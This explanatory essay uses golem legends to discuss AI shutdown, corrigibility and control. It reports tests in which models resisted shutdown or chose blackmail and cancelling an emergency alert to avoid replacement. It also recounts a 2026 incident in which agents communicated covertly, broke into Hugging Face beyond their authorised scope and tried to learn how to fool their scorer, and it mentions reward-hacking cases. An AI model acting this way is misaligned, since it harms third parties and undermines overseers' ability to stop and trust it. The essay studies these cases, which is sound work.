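A model's ability can also rise without new training. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The same model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A rabbi who measured each version of the golem only once would have missed this kind of growth.

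Size is another weak point in the comparison. Gershom Scholem's remark that computers shrink while golems grow is true of chips but not of the buildings that hold them, which now draw as much power as a city. Either way, size is a poor guide to harm. Culture.pl retells a legend about a golem made around 1800 in Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, that lit the stoves on the Sabbath. It got its orders the day before, so that nobody would break Sabbath law by giving them on the day. Once, somebody made a mistake in the order, and the golem burned down the whole town, though it had not grown at all. The mistake did so much damage because the golem was acting alone on the previous day's instructions, much like a software agent that somebody starts in the evening and checks in the morning.

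Elijah also had only one golem. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy can be of modest ability. A rabbi with 1,000 golems, each half his height, could reach every forehead and still not have time to unmake them all. For systems like this, the limit is how many people are available to check them, which a chart of the most capable model can't show.

The biggest difference is that the golem gets bigger but not smarter. It understands as much on day 14 as on day 1, so Elijah's trick of asking for help with his shoes works equally well whatever the golem's size. As language models become more capable, they also get better at understanding people, including the people who test them. The Chelm story is in books and on websites, so a model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned the trick.

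A golem that became cleverer as it grew would weaken the rabbi's control over it as well as make its forehead harder to reach. Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to, which suggests that AI can weaken human control in this way. The story can't help us judge whether a model would try this unasked, because Arnold's golem never understood enough to try anything.

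## Is erasing a letter like switching off an AI?

Rabbi Richard Baroff asks in the Atlanta Jewish Times whether people could turn AI systems off if safety required it, as Judah Loew did with the golem of Prague. The golem's off switch is simple, which makes the comparison attractive, but it is unreliable. Removing a letter or a slip of paper is supposed to leave only clay, and some writers on bioethics call this a "safety valve". In the stories, though, the switch is often out of reach, used too late or dangerous to use, and in one of the oldest it does not stop the golem at all.

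### From truth to death

Erasing the aleph from *emet*, "truth", spelled aleph, mem, tav, leaves *met*, "dead", because Hebrew writing usually omits the vowels. According to Jewish Virtual Library, the Talmud calls truth the seal of God, so the word on a golem's forehead is a kind of maker's mark.

Two medieval versions of a story about the prophet Jeremiah use the pun, and a Sefaria source sheet translates both. In each, Jeremiah and Ben Sira, his son in the legend, study the Book of Creation for three years and then make a man.

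In the version the sheet attributes to Judah the Pious, a leader of the German pietists, the man has *emet* on his forehead, as Adam did. He tells his makers that God erased a letter when he wanted Adam to die, and asks for the same. He says they must never make another man, because people would go wrong over him as they did in the time of Enosh, Adam's grandson, when idol worship began according to rabbinic tradition. He also tells them to "reverse the combination of the letters backwards." They erase the aleph, and he turns to ashes.

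In the other version, the words on the man are "The LORD God is truth", and he scrapes off the aleph himself with a knife he is holding, which leaves "The LORD God is dead". Collet, following Gershom Scholem, explains that Jeremiah tears his clothes because the inscription is now a blasphemy. The man answers with a parable about an architect who teaches two men his trade, then loses his customers when they set up on their own at lower prices. He says that now that Jeremiah and his son have made a man, people will say that these two are the only gods. Jeremiah asks what to do, and the man tells them to write the alphabets backwards in the earth they have strewn. They do so, and he crumbles to dust.

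In his encyclopedia entry, Scholem sums up the legend by saying that the golem "demands his own death". That fits Judah's version, although the sheet's English translation is milder ("I would like to do it"). The man with the knife shows his makers what they have done and tells them how to undo it when they ask, but he never asks to die.

The golem also delivers the whole parable after the aleph is gone. In his story, erasing the letter illustrates a point about blasphemy, and reversing the alphabet unmakes him. The version in which erasing a letter is enough to switch the golem off comes from the 17th-century legends of Chelm.

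In *Golems and God*, Idel says that someone who makes a man may be imitating God or trying to take God's place. Idel's ancient example of the second is Simon Magus, a magician in early Christian writings, who boasted that he had made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh, and had then turned the boy back into air. He kept a picture of the boy in his bedroom as proof. For Simon, unmaking the boy was another show of power, whereas Jeremiah decides afterwards that people should study these secrets but not use them.

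### The rabbi's Friday routine

In Leopold Weisel's standard version, Rabbi Loew brings the Prague golem to life by putting the shem, a slip bearing a name of God, into its mouth, not by writing a letter on its forehead. The golem does the chores all week but has to rest on the Sabbath, which begins at sunset on Friday, so Loew takes the slip out before then each week and the golem goes dead.

One Friday Loew forgets to remove the slip. The golem flies into a rage, tears down houses, throws rocks and uproots trees. By the time people tell Loew, the Sabbath has started, and Jewish law forbids both creating and destroying on that day. But the Old New Synagogue, the oldest in Prague, has not yet begun its service, and Weisel's narrator says that everything depends on that synagogue, so Loew still has a few minutes. He runs to the golem and tears out the slip, and the clay falls and breaks into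 pieces. After that he no longer wants such a dangerous servant.

An 1837 version also explains why the synagogue's congregation recites the psalm for the Sabbath day twice. Leiman reports that a similar 1836 version lacks this detail. Collet adds that in some tellings the clay falls on the rabbi and kills him.

The legal difficulty is a little artificial, because Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life. A golem throwing rocks in the street puts lives at risk, so Loew could have acted after sunset as well. But the deadline makes a better story, and it gives him a problem that people who run important systems will recognise, where the rules make stopping easy at one hour and hard at the next.

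### Four ways to fail

Together, the tales show four ways an off switch can fail. The person responsible may be unable to reach it, may use it too late, may have to trick the golem for it to work, or may be hurt by using it.

Elijah of Chelm can't easily erase the letter because his golem grows too tall for him to reach its forehead. A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a better position, because it can stop the program or cut the power. But some developers publish their models' files for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can stop only its own.

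Loew has a working way to stop the golem, but he forgets to use it. The flaw is that the golem keeps going by default. If the slip dissolved every Friday afternoon and Loew had to write a new one after the Sabbath, forgetting would leave him with an unswept house instead of a wrecked street. Engineers use the same idea when they give a program access that expires after a few hours unless a person renews it.

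Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, uses the golem as a model of "conditional activation and override" and connects such figures with the interruption of AI systems. He argues that the ethical risk comes far more from people giving up their responsibility than from the autonomy of machines. The Sabbath story supports him, because the only failure in it is that the rabbi forgets to deactivate the golem. His account fits less well with a machine that can interfere with its own override. People would still be responsible for building it, but remembering to switch it off might no longer be enough to stop it.

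Elijah gets around the problem of access by tricking the golem with the request about the shoes. Trickery may work only once on a machine that learns.

The last problem is the collapse, which crushes Elijah in Christoph Arnold's version. A bigger golem has more clay to fall. Similarly, shutting down an AI can do more harm the more people rely on it. Suppose a hospital has let an AI schedule its operations for three years and has stopped training anyone to do the job. Switching the system off takes a second, but the next morning nobody knows which patient goes to which surgeon. The hospital's managers might reasonably hesitate even if they found a serious fault, and they will hesitate longer every year.

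The Sefaria sheet's summary of Jacob Emden's version says that the golem "fought back" against Elijah, but in Leiman's translation Emden says only that it injured him. This injury is the only point in the Chelm tales where a golem might be resisting.

### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave the standard account of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a system that reasons well about its goals would by default have grounds to resist. They list four requirements for corrigibility.

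- The system tolerates its operators' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it changes itself or builds other systems.

This requires much more than a working switch. A machine that lets people press the button but doesn't alert them when the wire comes loose fails the third requirement, and one that hands its work to a helper with no button fails the fourth.

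A machine can resist being switched off without fear, a love of life or any ill will toward its owner. Suppose a machine scores one point for each litre it puts in a 100-litre barrel. After 50 litres, its owner walks over to press the stop button. If the machine allows this, it ends with 50 points. If it can disable the button in the time it takes to carry 5 litres, and so loses those 5, it ends with 95. A machine that chooses whatever leads to the highest score will disable the button. The same reasoning applies to almost any task that being switched off would interrupt.

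One remedy is to give the carrier points for stopping. A bonus of 30 is too small, since 50 plus 30 is still less than 95. A bonus of 60 brings the total to 110, more than the 100 it could get by finishing, so the carrier has a reason to get itself switched off. It might spill water on the floor to make the owner stop it.

The bonus that makes stopping and finishing equally good is 80 after 20 litres, 50 after 50 and 10 after 90, so it has to change with every trip. Soares and his colleagues examined a scheme of this kind that Armstrong had proposed, which they call utility indifference. An indifferent carrier neither guards the button nor tries to provoke its owner into pressing it. But if the button breaks and mending it would mean carrying one litre less, the carrier has no reason to mend it, because it gains nothing from a working button. Soares and his colleagues found no design that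 met all four requirements.

The argument assumes a machine that compares long-term outcomes, can tell that the button affects those outcomes and pursues little except its score. Language models learn from human text and from training in how to behave, and they don't necessarily work this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### The off-switch game

Soares and his colleagues assumed that the machine knew its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, drops that assumption. Its robot is trying to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

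Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, while switching off is worth 0. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the human in charge of the switch, even without a rule requiring it, because the human's decision contains information about what the human wants.

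Now suppose the robot is 95 percent sure its plan is good, and the human makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot waits, the human approves a good plan 80 percent of the time, which adds 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, and a bad one 20 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth 7.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the human.

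| Robot's confidence in the plan | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch itself off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

If a human errs 20 percent of the time, deferring to them is the robot's best choice only while its confidence is between about 33 and 89 percent. Below about 33 percent, it does better to switch itself off, and above about 89 percent, to act at once. At 95 percent confidence, it should defer only to a human who errs less than about 9.5 percent of the time, and at 99 percent confidence, only to one who errs less than 2 percent of the time. The robot's incentive to let a human switch it off comes from its uncertainty, so the incentive shrinks as the robot learns.

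If the 95 percent is accurate, the robot is right to ignore the human, because it does more good on average by acting on its own than by waiting for a person who often gets it wrong. The danger is overconfidence. Suppose the robot believes 95 percent when the true figure is 60. It acts at once and gets −2 on average, whereas waiting for even an error-prone human would have got it 3.2. The human's power to switch the robot off matters most when the robot has misjudged the situation, but a robot that is confident in its misjudgment won't wait for the human to decide.

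Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If programmers misdescribe the range of things humans might want, the robot can become confident in a wrong answer as it learns and lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argued that obedience to these commands should depend on something much smaller that engineers can verify, such as a single module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

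The game shows that a machine can have a good reason to accept an off switch, which the golem lacks. It does not show that any real system has the required kind of uncertainty about what humans want. Current language models have no explicit list of possible human wishes with a probability for each.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, directly tested whether models would resist a shutdown in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025). Palisade gave each model a series of simple maths problems to work through on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The instructions had told the model to allow this. Palisade counted the runs in which the model interfered.

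When Palisade instructed models to allow shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the same test always complied. Without the instruction, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). The models were told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. When they explicitly told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering.

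Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 runs with 13 models. The wording mattered a great deal, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect, and stronger, clearer instructions made interference less common. But Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered with shutdown in some conditions, and in the worst case a model did so 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt and intend them to take priority.

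Palisade also had a language model control a robot dog on patrol, with a shutdown button that a person could press. The model interfered with the shutdown in about half of the simulated runs and in a few of the ten runs with the physical robot, though ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

Ambiguous instructions explain o3's behaviour better than a wish to survive does, because one extra sentence about priorities should not remove such a wish. The 97 percent figure comes from the worst combination of model and wording, so it is a poor guide to how models usually behave. All these models are also more than a year old.

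Unclear instructions may explain why some models worked around their off switches in tests, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. People press stop buttons when something unforeseen happens, so they can't be expected to have said beforehand that the button overrides every other instruction. The rabbi's wife who wanted the golem to fill her water barrel also gave an unclear order. If an unclear order is enough to make a system work around its off switch, the system is not corrigible, whatever its reasons. The tests are therefore weak evidence that models want to keep running, but fairly good evidence that some of them put finishing a task ahead of being stopped.

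### Stopping the maker

Several golem stories end with the maker giving up golems altogether, and none of these makers has a rival who is also making them. Jeremiah stops practising what he has learned, and Weisel's Loew makes no more servants. Jewish Virtual Library records that Elijah of Vilna, the 18th-century Talmudist, told a pupil that he had begun to make a golem as a boy but gave it up when he saw a vision.

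In 2026, AI companies had to make decisions of this kind. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI was in the same position as the owner of Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, because it had the power to stop the agents but did not know that it needed to.

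The companies then paused parts of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's pause in September, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Date made public (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
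|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training by reward aimed at deploying its latest models | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of training by reward | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
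| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Accounts of the September pause differ on its cause. The Press Trust of India traces it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

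Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, like Loew's run through the streets. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to his Friday routine, because OpenAI held the model back before the public could use it. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

However, shelving a model does not unmake it, because the company normally keeps the files and can run it again within minutes. In the Prague legend, the golem's remains lie in the attic of the synagogue, but Leiman notes that neither the renovators who worked there in 1883 nor a film crew in 1984 found any trace of them.

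The August pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A pause of a few weeks gives people time to repair a known fault, but it does little about undiscovered faults or what a rival builds in the meantime.

Competition is the main reason stopping an AI development programme is harder than stopping a machine. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some of its work in August, but the new policy makes its decisions about pausing depend on what other companies are doing.

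In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Slowing AI this way would require several rivals to act together, whereas one person can erase the letter on a golem's forehead.

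### Would the golem bend down if it knew?

Arnold's golem looks corrigible because it obeys its master to the end, does not lie to him and bends down when he asks. But it also grows beyond his reach without warning him, and it bends down only because it doesn't know what he is about to do. Its cooperation is therefore no evidence of how it would respond to an honest request. A system that accepts shutdown only when it doesn't recognise what is happening will become harder to stop as it gets better at recognising things.

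Jeremiah's man understands perfectly and is honest with his makers. He tells them how to undo him and asks that they make no more like him. In the terms of the 2015 paper, though, he resembles the carrier whose bonus for stopping is too large, because he has his own view about whether he should exist and argues for it until his makers agree. A corrigible system might give the same warning, but it would have to go on working if its makers decided to keep it.

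Elijah never tries the test that would settle the question for the Chelm golem. He could have told the golem that it had grown too big and that he wanted to erase the letter on its forehead, then asked it to bend down.

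## Can a machine be dangerous without wanting to harm?

Elijah's golem would have had a reason to refuse his request only if it wanted something, such as to go on existing. The golems of the older tales want nothing. They hurt people because they have grown too big, because somebody forgot to remove a slip of paper, or because an order went wrong. Even the Prague golem's rage on the Sabbath has no target. In many stories about dangerous machines, by contrast, the machine has a grudge.

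### Creatures with a grudge

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature and runs away from it in disgust. The creature teaches itself to speak and read and tries to befriend a family, who beat it and drive it away. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor. It asks him to make it a companion and promises to live with her in the wilds of South America. Victor starts to build the companion but tears her apart, and the creature kills his closest friend and his bride.

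Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, and a factory sells them as cheap workers without feelings. Helena Glory, who wants to free them, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more human. A robot named Radius then says that he wants no master and would like to be one. The robots kill everyone on Earth except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

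*Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* lists Shelley and Čapek among the writers whom the golem legend may have influenced. This is chronologically possible, since Jakob Grimm published his version ten years before *Frankenstein*. If they did borrow from the legend, they added the creature's wish to do harm.

### How the golem became angry

Yudel Rosenberg's golem of 1909 has as much reason for a grudge as Frankenstein's creature. A group of men throw him down a well and stone him, but Loew forbids him to take revenge, and he obeys.

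In Paul Wegener's first golem film, from 1915, an antiques dealer finds the clay figure and revives it as a servant. It falls in love with the dealer's daughter, and when she rejects it, it commits several murders. Wegener's 1920 film returns to old Prague, where the golem saves the Jews from expulsion. Rabbi Loew's jealous assistant then sends it after the man Loew's daughter loves. It throws him from a tower and sets fire to the house, so this disaster still begins with a bad order.

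H. Leivick's 1921 play gives the golem the most to complain about. His spirit begs the rabbi not to make him. The rabbi makes him anyway, sends him to sleep in a ruined tower among beggars, and uses him to foil a plot to frame the Jews for murder. Once the danger has passed, the golem lies outside the synagogue calling for the rabbi, who tells him he is on his own. The golem then runs through the city killing Jews, and promises to stop only if the rabbi will stay with him forever. The rabbi agrees, then kills him.

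Leivick had personal reasons for writing about violence. When he was seven, a Pole attacked him for not taking off his hat as he passed a church, and the Russian government later sent him to Siberia for his politics. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* argues that 20th-century Jewish writers used the golem to explore answering violence with violence and to express their unease about it. If so, Leivick's golem is angry because of what people were doing to Jews, and his anger isn't evidence of how an artificial servant would behave.

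The usual modern summary, in which a rabbi makes a golem to protect his people and then loses control of it, fits Wegener's and Leivick's versions best. Rosenberg's protector never gets out of control, and the golems that do in the older tales are household servants. AI commentators who warn about a protector that turned on its own side are mostly describing Wegener's and Leivick's golems, perhaps without knowing it.

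| Story | What the creature wants | What sets off the harm | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelm golem (1674) | Nothing | It outgrows its maker's reach | Erasing the letter sooner |
| Prague golem (1847) | Nothing | Loew forgets the slip | Remembering the slip |
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Company, then revenge | Rejection, and the loss of its companion | Kindness |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | To be the master | People give some robots human feelings and arm others as soldiers | Doing neither, or freeing them |
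| Leivick's golem (1921) | The rabbi's company | The rabbi abandons him | Staying with him, or never making him |

A creature with a grudge also gives warning. Frankenstein's creature announces that it will be with Victor on his wedding night, and Radius tells people directly what he wants. Elijah's golem never shows hostility, so someone watching for hostility would have judged it safe even on the day it crushed Elijah.

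### Why harm needs no malice

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine can be dangerous without being hostile. A chess-playing robot that reasons well about how to win more games may resist being unplugged, because it can't win while it is off, just as a machine filling a barrel might disable its stop button. It may also try to get hold of other machines for their computing power, though nobody gave it either aim. Researchers call such aims *instrumental goals*, because the system pursues them only as a means to the goal it was given.

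Suppose a water-carrying machine scores one point for every litre it delivers in a day. With one 10-litre bucket, it makes 20 trips and scores 200. If it spends one trip's worth of time taking a second 10-litre bucket from a neighbour's shed, it makes 19 trips with two buckets and scores 380. The machine doesn't want to harm the neighbour, but its score doesn't account for his need for the bucket if his house catches fire.

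*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to make paper clips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the resulting danger in 2008: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

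A small calculation shows why so many goals would lead to the same means, such as staying switched on. Suppose a machine's world can end up in ten ways, and in one of them the machine is switched off at the start. If its goal were a random ranking of the ten outcomes, being switched off would come top one time in ten. The other nine times, the machine would have to stay on to get its top-ranked outcome. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

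However, nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Developers train a system towards some behaviours and away from others, and they can train it to stop when told. The size of the task matters too. A carrier that has all day to fill one 100-litre barrel gains nothing from taking the neighbour's bucket. So the argument shows that a strong planner with an open-ended goal would have a reason to take things and resist interference unless something in its goal or training outweighed that reason. It doesn't show how strong the reason is in any existing system.

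### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his account, people want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, built those wants into the brains we reason with. Computers did not evolve this way, so he saw no reason for an intelligent one to want to enslave anybody.

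Bostrom could accept almost all of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But Pinker concluded that a machine won't seek power unless it has a taste for it, while Bostrom argues that a machine might seek power without any such taste, because power is useful for nearly everything.

The golem story is a partial answer to Pinker's objection. In Christoph Arnold's version, Elijah's golem kills its maker even though it has no rivals, ambition or ancestors. An artificial being can therefore be dangerous without anything like human psychology, at least in a story. But the golem grows by magic and never seeks power, so the tale illustrates harm without malice and does not support the claim that machines would gather resources on their own.

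Pinker also replied separately to the worry about accidental harm. One of his examples is an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He called such scenarios self-refuting because, like Richard Loosemore, he thought a brilliant machine would not misunderstand what people meant, and because he thought brilliant engineers would not give control to a machine they had not tested.

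The point about blunders has not held up well. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's programming tasks even though it could correctly state that the user wouldn't want it to.

The point about testing is stronger. Elijah put an untried golem to work in his own home, with no colleague checking on him. Modern engineers work under rules and inspections, and Pinker noted that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early 20th century. He could add that a golem needs only mud and a word, while a computer needs people to build its chips and supply its electricity. He wrote that without their cooperation, an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

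Societies reached those figures after a great many accidents. People could count the dead, find the faulty machine and change its design before building the next one. Whether this method works for AI depends on whether failures appear early and do limited damage while people are still learning. Researchers have since tested models for this kind of behaviour in staged scenarios, and in 2026 one failure spread from a test to another company's computers.

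### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025) described the best-known experiment for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. The researchers placed a model inside a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The model learned from them that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers had left it two real options, to accept being replaced or to threaten to expose the engineer.

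Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 percent.

In a more extreme version, a company executive faced a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models were willing to cancel it when the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with theirs. Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived" and noted that real deployments usually give a model other choices, such as raising an objection with someone.

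In these accounts the models use the engineer's affair as leverage and show no sign of disliking him. The accounts still look like stories of revolt, and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, wrote of models devising "malicious plans to ensure their continued existence". The plans were certainly harmful, but Anthropic's researchers wrote that the models had "calculated" blackmail as the best path, which is how a system would treat an instrumental goal. Survival was not always at stake. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, models also leaked confidential documents when the company's goals conflicted with the objectives they had been given.

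*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, questions this whole line of research by comparing studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and for some years researchers thought they were close to conversing with another species. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

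Terrace had looked for a more mundane explanation, and Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same. They ask for control conditions, fewer anecdotes and less language that credits models with thoughts and wishes. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A 96 percent blackmail rate in a scenario where the model could only do harm or fail shows that models can blackmail and will do so under pressure, but not how often they would in an office where they could write to the engineer's manager instead.

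Summerfield and colleagues point out that the text models learn from is full of people's schemes for deceiving others and gaining power, so models could copy them. This possible explanation is a problem for Pinker because, although natural selection never shaped a language model, it did shape the people whose writing the model was trained on. A model could act like a resentful employee in a thriller because it was trained on many thrillers. That would make it dangerous in the way a rebel is, whether or not it resented anything.

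### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence about motives in one respect, because nobody scripted it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden code called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the assigned weakness.

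Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they got into private databases and repositories.

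Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the flag improperly. At Hugging Face, they mainly hoped to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers.

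The investigators used AI tools to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
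| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is anger at people, fear of being switched off or a wish for freedom. The attack was also useless for its purpose. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

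The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. These concerns rarely changed what agents did. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

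Some of the agents also agreed to experiments that would probably wreck their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result, which neither *R.U.R.* nor a theory of self-preservation would predict. In one go-ahead message, the volunteer was asked whether it accepted "permadeath". Cotra wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that agents pressed each other into these sacrifices "in a very human way".

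Here the warning from Summerfield and colleagues applies again. "Altruism" and "sacrifice" are words for people, and there is a more ordinary explanation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Some volunteers also reasoned that they would probably fail anyway and had little to lose. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to check the classification behind the table in detail. Even so, they would probably have noticed a widespread hatred of humans, because the agents wrote freely about cheating and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

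The incident weakens Pinker's reply about testing, because it happened during a test. In 2019 he could write that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In June and July 2026, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal software stores. They did so to raise their scores and had no plans for the company. They also reached Hugging Face without anyone's willing cooperation, by using login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet.

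What happened afterward supports him a little more. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer. That is the kind of feedback he had in mind, though it came only after the attack.

Cotra thinks a milder response would be a mistake. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression that nobody could check, and her reason matters more than the number. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she thinks they could easily have hidden their tracks from people if passing had required it.

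### Golem, rebel or neither?

The July agents resemble the golem in their motives, since people gave them a task and they kept at it with no cause of their own. Their organisation is closer to that of Čapek's robots, who coordinate across the world, than to that of a single servant in a kitchen. The golem has no idea that it is doing wrong, while the robots know what they are doing and believe they are justified. Unlike either, the agents wrote down that their actions were out of bounds, offered no grievance as an excuse, and went on because the task required it.

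The models in the blackmail experiments are harder to classify, because the researchers had scripted most of the scenario. Their behavior looks like rebellion, but their reported reasoning is more consistent with protecting a task or position than with taking revenge.

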